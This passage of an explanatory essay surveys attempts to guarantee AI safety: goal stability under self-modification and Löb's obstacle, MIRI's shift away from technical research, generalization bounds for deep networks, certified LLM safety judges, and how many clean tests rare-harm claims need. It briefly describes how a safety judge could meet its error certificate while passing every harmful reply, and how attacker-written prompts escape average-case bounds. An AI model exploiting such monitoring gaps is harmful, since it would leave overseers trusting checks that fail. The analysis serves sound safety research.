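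Yudkowsky did not think that an AI able to change its goals would necessarily want to, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die. But an AI could change its goals by mistake. He compared this problem with that of engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors and cannot correct it after manufacture. The engineers use formal proof, which people guide and machines check. A human reader would probably miss an error somewhere in ten billion steps, but a machine-checked proof of that length is as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that could both invent designs and check them this way might keep its goals through a very large number of rewrites, though he did not present this as the only way to keep them stable.

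The arithmetic is the same as Dijkstra's for programs with many components. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that 100 rewrites all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 rewrites it is about 1 in 23,000. For a million rewrites to have a 99% chance of all succeeding, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million per rewrite.

These figures assume a constant failure rate. If each rewrite halved the risk of the next one, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk would stay below 2% however many rewrites followed. Proof is therefore not the only way to stop risks from compounding. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that works within a similar limit. It accepts a change to itself only with a statistical certificate that counts against a fixed error budget, and it leaves the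 large model at its core unchanged.

Proof does not remove the risk, but it can keep the risk from growing with each rewrite. If there is a 10% chance that the axioms misdescribe the hardware, and nothing else can go wrong, the AI has about a 90% chance of success over 100 proved rewrites and the same chance over a million.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky described his research programme as a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent *tiles*, like a repeating floor pattern, if it builds successors that keep the relevant properties and build their own successors in the same way.

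In a simple version, agent A acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. T could be ordinary arithmetic plus a description of the agent's world. A considers replacing itself with B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Before doing so, A must prove in T that B is safe. B will do only what T proves safe, so A's proof needs the principle that whatever T proves is true.

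Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T already proves S. The argument uses a self-referring statement L, built to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then S is true":

1. Suppose T proves L. Then it also proves "if T proves L, then S is true". T can verify its own proofs, so it proves "T proves L" as well. Putting these together, it proves S.
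2. By assumption, if T proves S, then S is true. So if T proves L, then S is true.
3. Step 2 has just established L, and all the reasoning can take place inside T. So T proves L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give S.

Now let S be "0 = 1". If T could prove that all its own proofs are reliable, that would cover any proof of S, and T would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable. A could still check each of B's actions separately, but then B could never do anything that A had not already worked out, and there would be little point in building a more capable successor.

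One partial solution is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can approve only an agent with a still weaker theory, so an agent that starts with 100 such layers can rewrite itself at most 100 times. The 2013 paper also offered constructions that avoid this loss of strength but require further technical assumptions.

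*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a later forum post, describes a program that can accept itself as its own successor. The program requires that a successor cannot lose in fewer steps than the program itself, rather than requiring proof that the successor will never lose. The people analysing the program still have to assume that arithmetic is sound to show that it never loses, but the program does not have to prove that assumption.

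Most of this work concerns idealised agents that act only on proofs, but real agents are uncertain about the world and about calculations they have not finished. *Understanding Trust*, by Abram Demski and colleagues, gives basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, considers an agent that predicts its own future choices imperfectly. Any error in its predictions carries over in full to the final guarantee, so the agent has to reduce the error to zero as it learns. No such result yet covers the large trained models that companies deploy.

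### Nobody had written down the property

Even a complete solution to the problem posed by Löb's theorem would show only that an agent's successors keep a property P. Critics mainly object that nobody had an agreed formal statement of P when P is supposed to mean "does not harm people". De Millo and colleagues made the same point about payroll programs in 1979, but a mistake with AI agents could do much more harm.

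CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov*, by a rescue roboticist, gives an example of how far a formal property can be from the intended one. A researcher told the press that a robot met Asimov's First Law because it avoided people, but it actually avoided sources of heat. A proof that the robot never touches anything warm would not have protected a person in well-insulated clothing.

Yudkowsky knew of this difficulty. His chapter distinguishes technical failure, in which an AI does not work as its builders intended, from philosophical failure, in which they intended the wrong thing. Proof can help only with technical failure. The work on Löb's theorem could still be worth doing, because an AI that rewrites itself must preserve its goals, whatever they are. But it did not establish which goals to preserve. Later proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" also depend on someone writing the specification.

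### What MIRI said about proof

MIRI's own writing does not support the common belief that it expected to prove a real AI safe. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, published a post titled *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which used the example of an encryption scheme by Michael Rabin. Rabin had proved in 1979 that breaking the scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. The proof did not cover an attacker who could get messages of their choice decrypted, and such an attacker can recover the key.

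In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he was not talking about provable safety when he called AI alignment extremely hard. He would accept an AI that carried out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

By then MIRI had changed direction. In 2017 it began moving effort into new research that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, its executive director, said in 2018 that the researchers were looking for foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks. He called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about such systems without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default.

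In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed, because Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer hopeful enough about it to make it the main effort. This judgement did not cover the earlier work on Löb's theorem. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It thought research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people.

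## Generalization bounds and how deep networks escaped them

MIRI's researchers wanted a proof about an agent but had no formal statement of what to prove. Learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, avoids part of that difficulty. Its theorems use examples labelled with the right answers, so nobody has to write down the rule for recognising a pedestrian. A *generalization bound* is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a trained model will be wrong on new examples from the same source.

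The theorems are correct, but for large neural networks the bound on the error rate is usually above 100%. Every model satisfies such a bound, so it gives no information, and researchers call it *vacuous*.

### Probably approximately correct

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for programs that learn from random examples. With high probability, the program must find a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of new examples from the same source. This is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning. "Approximately" allows a small error, usually written ε, and "probably" allows a small chance δ that the examples were too unrepresentative to learn from.

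The simplest PAC bound assumes that the program chooses from a finite list H of candidate rules, and that it sees m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list then satisfies

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where |H| is the number of rules on the list and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a single rule that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Its training error is an average over m independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²).
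2. The program picks its rule after seeing the data, and it may pick one that looks good by luck. The guarantee therefore has to cover the whole list. The chance that at least one of the |H| rules misleads by more than t is at most |H| × e^(−2mt²).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 emails to train a spam filter and wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. For one filter chosen in advance, the square root adds 1.2 percentage points to the training error. Choosing the best of 1,000 filters adds 2.2 points, and choosing the best of a million adds 2.9. The added term grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of filters.

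### Counting labellings

Many kinds of rule have infinitely many versions. A rule that calls a number "large" if it exceeds a threshold has one version for every possible threshold, so ln|H| is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem around 1970 by counting the ways the rules can label a given set of examples instead of counting the rules, since rules that label the examples identically make the same errors on them.

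A set of rules *shatters* some examples if it can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples the rules can shatter. Threshold rules, which call a number large if it exceeds some cutoff, have VC dimension 1. They can label any single number either way, but they can never call the smaller of two numbers large and the larger one not. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have VC dimension 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any four points in all sixteen.

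Once the number of examples m exceeds the VC dimension d, the hypotheses in H can label the examples in at most (em/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. For straight lines and 100 points, this limit is about 744,000, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, conceivable labellings. The limit can replace |H| in a bound much like the one above.

Baum and Haussler (1989) applied this theory to neural networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* They considered networks of *threshold units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. For a network with N units and W weights (counting the thresholds), they showed that the VC dimension is at most 2W × log₂(eN), a bound that grows roughly with the number of weights.

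They derived from this how many training examples are enough for a network with W weights and N units. If the network is trained on at least (32W/ε) × ln(32N/ε) examples and gets at most a fraction ε/2 of them wrong, it will almost certainly get at most a fraction ε of new examples wrong. For a network with 1,000 weights, 50 units and a target of 90% accuracy on new examples, the formula gives about 3.1 million training examples.

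Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too high and suspected that the logarithm was unnecessary. Without either factor, the requirement is W/ε examples. For 90% accuracy that is ten per weight, or 10,000 in this case. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

Conversely, they proved that for networks with one hidden layer, any learning method that uses fewer than about W/ε examples will fail a fixed share of the time on *some* source of examples. This is a worst-case result. A real task, such as recognising handwritten digits, may be much easier than the worst case, and the theorem does not establish how many examples it needs.

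### Small weights

Practice soon moved away from the rule of thumb. Bartlett wrote in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996) that the VC bounds "seem loose", because networks often did well with considerably fewer examples than weights. He offered an explanation based on the size of the weights instead of their number.

Bartlett's theorem applies to units with a smooth output instead of a hard threshold. It uses a stricter version of the VC dimension, the *fat-shattering dimension*, which counts a set of examples as shattered only if the network can produce every labelling by a certain margin. The output of a network with small weights changes only gradually as the input changes, so the network cannot easily give confident, opposite answers to similar examples. A two-layer network with unlimited units and limited weights can have an infinite VC dimension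 but a finite fat-shattering dimension.

Let A be the largest total size of the weights going into any unit, and ℓ the number of layers. Ignoring some logarithms, Bartlett's bound adds a term proportional to

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) × √((ln n)/m)

to the share of training examples that the network fails to classify correctly by a clear margin. Here n is the number of inputs and c is a constant. The number of weights does not appear. This supported two techniques that engineers already used to keep weights small, *weight decay*, which penalises large weights during training, and *early stopping*.

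The exponent on A is the weak point because it grows with depth. In a two-layer network it is 3, so doubling A multiplies the added term by 8, but in a five-layer network it is 15, and doubling A multiplies the term by 32,768. The theorem showed that a large network could in principle generalize well from few examples, but it did not give a usable figure for a deep one.

### The bound for an image network

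Twenty years later Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, studied networks of the size then in common use. One was a small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters. They trained it on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". With no measures against overfitting, it correctly classified all 50,000 training images and 85.75% of the 10,000 test images.

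A computer usually stores each parameter in 32 bits. The network therefore has 1,649,402 × 32, or about 52.8 million bits, and the list H of all networks of this shape contains 2 to the power of 52.8 million members. Its natural logarithm is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 images the added term is

√(36.6 million / 100,000) ≈ 19

The theorem limits the network's error rate to 1,900%, which is no limit at all because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The term for δ is too small to matter. The developer would need about 18 million images to bring the added term just below 1, and about 1.8 billion to bring it down to 0.1. Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb would call for about 11.6 million images to reach 85.75% accuracy, which the network reached with 50,000. That rule applies only roughly here because it concerns networks with two possible answers.

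A loose bound might still have the right form. A better count of the networks, or a better measure of their complexity, might lower it from 19 to near the real difference between training and test error. Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to test this.

### Training on random labels

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" describes an experiment that replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one chosen at random. One photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck" and another "ship". Because the labels were unrelated to the images, learning them could not help a network classify new images. The experiment used the same networks, training procedure and settings as for the true labels. The table gives the results without weight decay or other techniques against overfitting. Random guessing gets 10% on the test.

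| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

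The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

The result also held on a much larger dataset, ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A full-sized Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set, where guessing gets 0.1%. With weight decay and *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, it still reached 91.18% on the training set. On true labels, these two techniques and the use of altered copies of the training images together raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%.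 Since the network reached 59.80% without any of them, they do not explain its ability to generalize.

### Why the usual explanations fail

The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 90 percentage points on random labels and about 14 points on true labels. The network, the training procedure and the number of images were the same in both cases. A bound that depends only on those three things, and holds for any source of examples, gives the same number for both cases, so it must be at least about 90 points even for the true labels. Three standard kinds of bound have this problem.

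*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a family of models can fit random labels, so the experiment comes close to measuring it. It is the best agreement any model in the family can reach with labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin toss, averaged over all possible tosses. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect fit. The bound adds roughly this score to the training error. Since networks fit random labels perfectly, the score is close to 1, and a bound of training error plus 1 is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the definition uses two, but Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for the result to change with two.

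If a network architecture can fit every labelling of 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, and a useful VC bound needs considerably more examples than the VC dimension. Fitting one random labelling does not prove that the network could fit them all, but Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. Their cropped CIFAR-10 images have 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 weights are enough for all 50,000 images. The small Inception network has 16 times as many weights, although in a different arrangement.

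*Uniform stability* is a property of the training procedure, not of the family of models. It measures the most that the loss on any example can change when one training example is swapped for another. If no single example has much influence, a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data. But a network can memorise a wrong label, such as "truck" for a photograph of a frog. Removing that photograph and retraining the network would cut its chance of giving that label from 100% to about 10%, so the procedure is unstable. Because uniform stability takes the worst case over all possible data, the procedure scores just as badly when the labels are true.

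Weight size did not explain generalization. Zhang and colleagues tested linear models, where the usual training procedure picks the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this solution had a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images in a standard way, the error fell to 0.6%, even though the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

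Bartlett had pointed out in 1996 that the bounds were weak, though the experiment is sometimes credited with that discovery. Others had argued from experiments in 2014 that the number of units does not determine how well a network generalizes. The new experiment showed that sharper constants could not repair large families of bounds, because those bounds ignored the one thing that differed between the two runs. A useful bound would have to depend on the data and on the particular network that training found.

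### Charging for distance from a prior

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) produced such a bound within about a year, using *PAC-Bayes* theory, which dates from the late 1990s. The finite bound includes the same ln|H| term whichever network on the list is chosen. PAC-Bayes lets the developer decide in advance that some networks are more plausible than others.

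Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over all settings of the weights, called the *prior*. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution Q, the *posterior*, concentrated on settings that work well. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖P), which is 0 if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on settings that are unlikely under P. If P gives equal probability to every network on a finite list H, and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the penalty is exactly ln|H|, as before.

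The charge is lower if Q can stay spread out. A weight that works equally well anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5 takes less information to specify than one that must be 0.41372. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that training tends to find networks surrounded by many others that are nearly as good, and they set out to measure this:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on 55,000 MNIST images, with only two labels, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9.
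2. They replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value.
3. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the bell curves over 200,000 steps to make the bound as small as possible. This widened the curves wherever that did little harm to the training error.
4. They computed the bound, using a prior centred on the network's random starting weights.

One of their networks had about 471,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, its complexity term in the finite bound would be about 10.4 million. The PAC-Bayes term was 5,144, about 2,000 times smaller, which comes to about 0.094 per training image. The theorem combines this with the training error of 2.8%, using a formula somewhat sharper than the square root above, and gives an upper limit of 16.1% on the error.

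Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on error were between 16% and 22%. For comparison, the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension of these networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million. With random labels, the complexity term rose to 201,131 and the error bound became vacuous, as it should, because that network had learned nothing that applied to new images.

The bounds apply to a *stochastic* network, which draws fresh weights from Q each time it classifies an image, not to the network that ordinary training produced. They are also far from tight, since testing the stochastic networks on held-out images bounded their error at about 3% with much less work. The images were also easy to classify. The result was therefore little help to anyone who wanted to vouch for a product, but it showed that useful bounds are possible in principle for networks with more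 parameters than examples. John Langford and Rich Caruana had used the same idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Other researchers developed bounds from the size of the weights, how far they moved from their starting values, and similar quantities. Most of these bounds were huge, but they might still have explained why one network generalizes better than another. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these bounds change with the amount of training data.

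Researchers trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, updating the weights after every image, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a clear margin. As the number of training images m grew, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43. Two well-known generalization bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting point with more data. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error to less than a third but make the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better when the researchers updated the weights after larger batches of images.

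Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to *uniform convergence*, the method in step 2 of the proof of the finite bound, which requires training error to be close to true error for every model on the list at once. They built a case in which this method fails even after the natural improvement of shortening the list as far as possible, to only the models that the training procedure produces.

Each example in this case has a few useful numbers, which reveal its label, and a very large number D of useless ones, which are random noise. A simple linear model learns from m examples in one step. In units where the useful numbers add 4 to the model's score for the correct label, the noise works out as follows:

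- On a training example, the model has absorbed that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The score is about 36, so the answer is correct.
- On a new example, the noise is unrelated to anything the model has absorbed. If D is 1,000 times m, it typically adds or subtracts about 1. The score stays near 4, and the answer is almost always correct.
- On a copy of a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the noise subtracts 32. The score is about −28, and the answer is wrong.

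Reversing the noise in the whole training set produces a new set in which the model gets every example wrong, although its true error is close to 0. Random noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the reversed set is exactly as likely as the original, and a bound cannot exclude it as an unlikely sample. Uniform convergence requires the model's error on such sets to match its true error, but the two differ by almost 1. Any bound that relies on uniform convergence is therefore nearly vacuous, even though every model on the shortened list generalizes almost perfectly.

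A neural network did the same thing in an experiment. It learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1, and it classified new points well. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong.

These are constructed cases, so the "may" in the title is appropriate. The proof covers bounds that limit the difference between training and true error in both directions, which includes the standard ones, but it does not cover training with weight decay. In the linear case, a modified model that ignores the noise would have a small bound, but the bound would not carry over to the original model. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested that the successful bounds, such as Dziugaite and Roy's, might work because modifying the network removes this kind of noise.

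### Certified surrogates

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) carry a bound from a modified network back to the original. They train a *surrogate*, a simpler model with a good bound, and compare its answers with the original network's on images neither was trained on. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, which can be measured without correct labels.

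Their original networks had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the 99%-confidence limits on those errors from different kinds of surrogate and from two older methods that need no surrogate.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate that compresses well | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate trained on a subset chosen by an algorithm (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
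| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Older bound from dividing up the input space | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Older bound from weight size | about 3 × 10^8 % | about 4 × 10^21 % |

The best result in the table relies least on learning theory, because the surrogate was learned from a random subset of the labelled images and the rest served as an ordinary held-out test for it. For CIFAR-10, the method also needed roughly 9,000 unlabelled images to measure disagreement between the surrogate and the original network. Labelling those images and testing the original network on them directly would limit its error to roughly 6.5%, compared with 17.36% from this method. The method is useful when labels are expensive and unlabelled data are cheap, which Bazinet and colleagues consider the common case.

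They also tested two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using a measure of loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2, which is about twice as large, had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, which is close to the maximum and so guarantees little.

### Short descriptions of large models

Other recent work describes a trained model in as few bits as possible. If a coding scheme fixed before training describes the model in L bits, then L × ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the finite bound. A short description therefore keeps this term small, however many parameters the model has. For a fine-tuned large language model, the description only has to cover the changes, because the original model existed before fine-tuning.

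Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to models that learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. These models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Zhu and colleagues move all the randomness into a list of random numbers drawn separately from the model. For a given model, the prompt and these numbers determine the output, so the usual argument applies.

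Their procedure first trains a *teacher* model without any limit on size. A *student* model then learns to imitate the teacher, but its change from the original model may involve only a few adjustable numbers, sometimes just one, which the researchers round off. The bound depends on how many bits describe the student's change, not on the search that led to it. For example, with 10,000 training prompts and enough generated answers per prompt that their number hardly matters, a 100-bit change lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a 1,000-bit change lowers it by about 19.

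The students kept 84 to 97% of the teachers' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and translating questions into database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11% of the adjusted model's. These margins are much better than Dziugaite and Roy's. The guarantees hold only if the original model is independent of the training prompts, which it would not be if the prompts had appeared in the text it first learned from.

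*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) deals with the harder case of a language model trained from scratch. It also uses a teacher and a student, but here the student generates its own training data. At each step, the student produces many candidate batches of text from a shared list of random numbers, and the teacher, which learns from real text, selects one for the student to train on. A receiver can generate the same candidates, so it needs only the starting point and the list of selections to reconstruct the student. Each selection takes few bits when the teacher and student already agree.

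For models trained on the usual 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, the code comes to about 1 bit per parameter, compared with 4 bits in the best earlier bounds. Qiu and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit on the gap between average loss on training text and on new text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Giving equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 results in a loss of 10.8. The two main terms of the formula add about 2.0 to the training loss at 4 bits per parameter and about 0.64 at 1 bit. A further term depends on how much the loss varies between tokens.

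The bound improved as the models grew, because larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected when a model begins to memorise. Both results suggest that code length reflects what a network has learned more closely than parameter count does. But the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher. The researchers also compute the code's length without producing the code, because finding the selections would take far too long.

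### Average error and harm

Despite the random-label experiment, non-vacuous bounds now exist for neural networks with billions of parameters, and the methods for proving them are improving. But these bounds limit only the average error over examples from one source, so they are poorly suited to ruling out harmful behaviour.

A model with a guaranteed error of at most 1% could fail on every request from one user in a hundred. It could also answer every ordinary request correctly and fail on every request an attacker writes, if such requests were rare in the training data. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to a different source of prompts, but the extension requires prompts from that source with checkable answers. The bound then has no penalty for the model's complexity and relies on the same statistics as an ordinary test.

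The bounds also need a definition of error that a computer can apply to every example. Such definitions exist for predicting the next token and for passing a program's tests. For harm, people have to label examples according to a written policy, and the bound then limits how often the model disagrees with their labels. This is the same difficulty of stating the property, although the labels make it easier to work with.

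Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, come closest to a bound on safety. They study *judges*, language models that read another model's responses and classify them as safe or unsafe. They adjust an existing judge to a new policy using very few numbers. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, storing those numbers more compactly reduced the adjustment from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 labelled responses and 95% confidence, the finite bound would then add about 5 percentage points to the training error instead of 14. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper formula than the finite bound.

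The certificate holds for a fixed judge and generating model. It must be recomputed if the developer changes the generating model's weights or system prompt, or if users begin to send different prompts. It bounds the judge's errors but not how often the generating model produces something harmful.

A good average can conceal even the judge's own failures to detect harm, as it could conceal the bankruptcies in the tests of expert systems. Suppose a judge reads a million responses a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and its certificate limits its error to 5%. If it approved every response, it would be wrong 1% of the time, so it would meet the certificate while letting through all 10,000 harmful responses.

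## What a test can guarantee, in numbers

The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2016 misclassified 14.25% of its 10,000 test images. The finite bound, which counts the network's parameters, guaranteed only that its error was at most 1,900%. Another theorem uses the test result to give a far tighter limit, without counting parameters.

### The theorem behind a held-out test

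A *held-out test* uses examples that nobody used to train or choose the model. Because the developer fixes the model before looking at these examples, the finite bound covers only one rule. The term ln|H| is then 0, which leaves Hoeffding's inequality.

The proof of that inequality shows where its assumptions are used. Let p be the model's true error rate and n the number of test examples. Score each example 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The risk is a lucky test, in which the average score is at least some margin t below p.

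1. Pick a positive number s, give each example the value e^(s(p − score)), and multiply the n values together. In a lucky test the product is at least e^(snt).
2. A quantity that is never negative reaches a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. The chance of a lucky test is therefore at most the average of the product times e^(−snt).
3. If the examples are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Each of those is at most e^(s²/8), which holds for any score between 0 and 1.
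4. The chance is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt). Choosing s = 4t makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2nt²).

Setting the result equal to δ and solving for t gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is the square root of ln(1/0.05)/20,000, or about 0.012. The network's true error is therefore at most about 15.5%. A network with a thousand times as many parameters would have the same margin of 1.2 points. To cut the margin to a tenth, the developer would need 100 times as many images.

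Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, offered bounds of this kind as guarantees for deep networks, in reply to the puzzle of the random labels. Their theorem uses *validation data*, held-out examples that developers use to compare candidate models, so the bound accounts for the number of candidates. With 10,000 examples and a billion candidates, a model's true error exceeds its validation error by at most 6.94 percentage points, with 90% confidence. If the errors vary very little, as they do for models that are wrong about once in 400 examples, that margin falls to 0.49 points. Kawaguchi and colleagues also suggested that deep learning generalizes partly because developers search for models that do well on validation data. This leaves open why the search finds good models at all, but a guarantee for a finished model doesn't require an answer. Dziugaite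 and Roy's results show how much looser a bound becomes when it has to rely on training data.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The test examples come from the same source as the examples the model will meet in use.
- They are independent of one another.
- Nobody used them to train or choose the model.

### Trials without a failure

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when failures are rare. If a model gets all 10,000 test examples right, the inequality gives an upper limit of 1.2% on its error rate, but a simpler argument gives 0.03%.

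If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which means n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces its formal statement to a 1983 medical paper.

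| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 harmful reply in 100 prompts | 299 prompts |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 prompts |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | about 3 million prompts |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Modest claims need few tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying controllers that learn by trial and error, needs only about 45 clean runs in a simulator to support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Kaur makes the same point about language models. A clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, limits the rate of harmful replies to 0.57%. That is useful evidence about common kinds of harm but weak evidence about rare ones, because a model that gives a harmful reply to one such request in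 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially considers two harm rates equally likely, one half the other. The regulator should ask for 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. Comparing two models takes more testing than showing that one model's harm rate is below some limit. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%.

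Testing for a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million prompts, which a service that answers a billion a day could run in about four minutes. But a person judging the replies at one minute each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of working time. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms to check. A model that passed could still give up to about 1,000 harmful replies a day on that service.

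*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars do no worse, 100 of them would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for about 12.5 years without a death. Estimating their true death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars do no worse on injuries would take only about 3.9 million miles without one.

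If one reply in the sample is harmful, a tester needs about 4.7 million prompts instead of 3 million to claim that fewer than one in a million replies are harmful. A developer who corrects the fault and continues testing cannot simply count the earlier trials, because they were run on a different system.

### Software that must almost never fail

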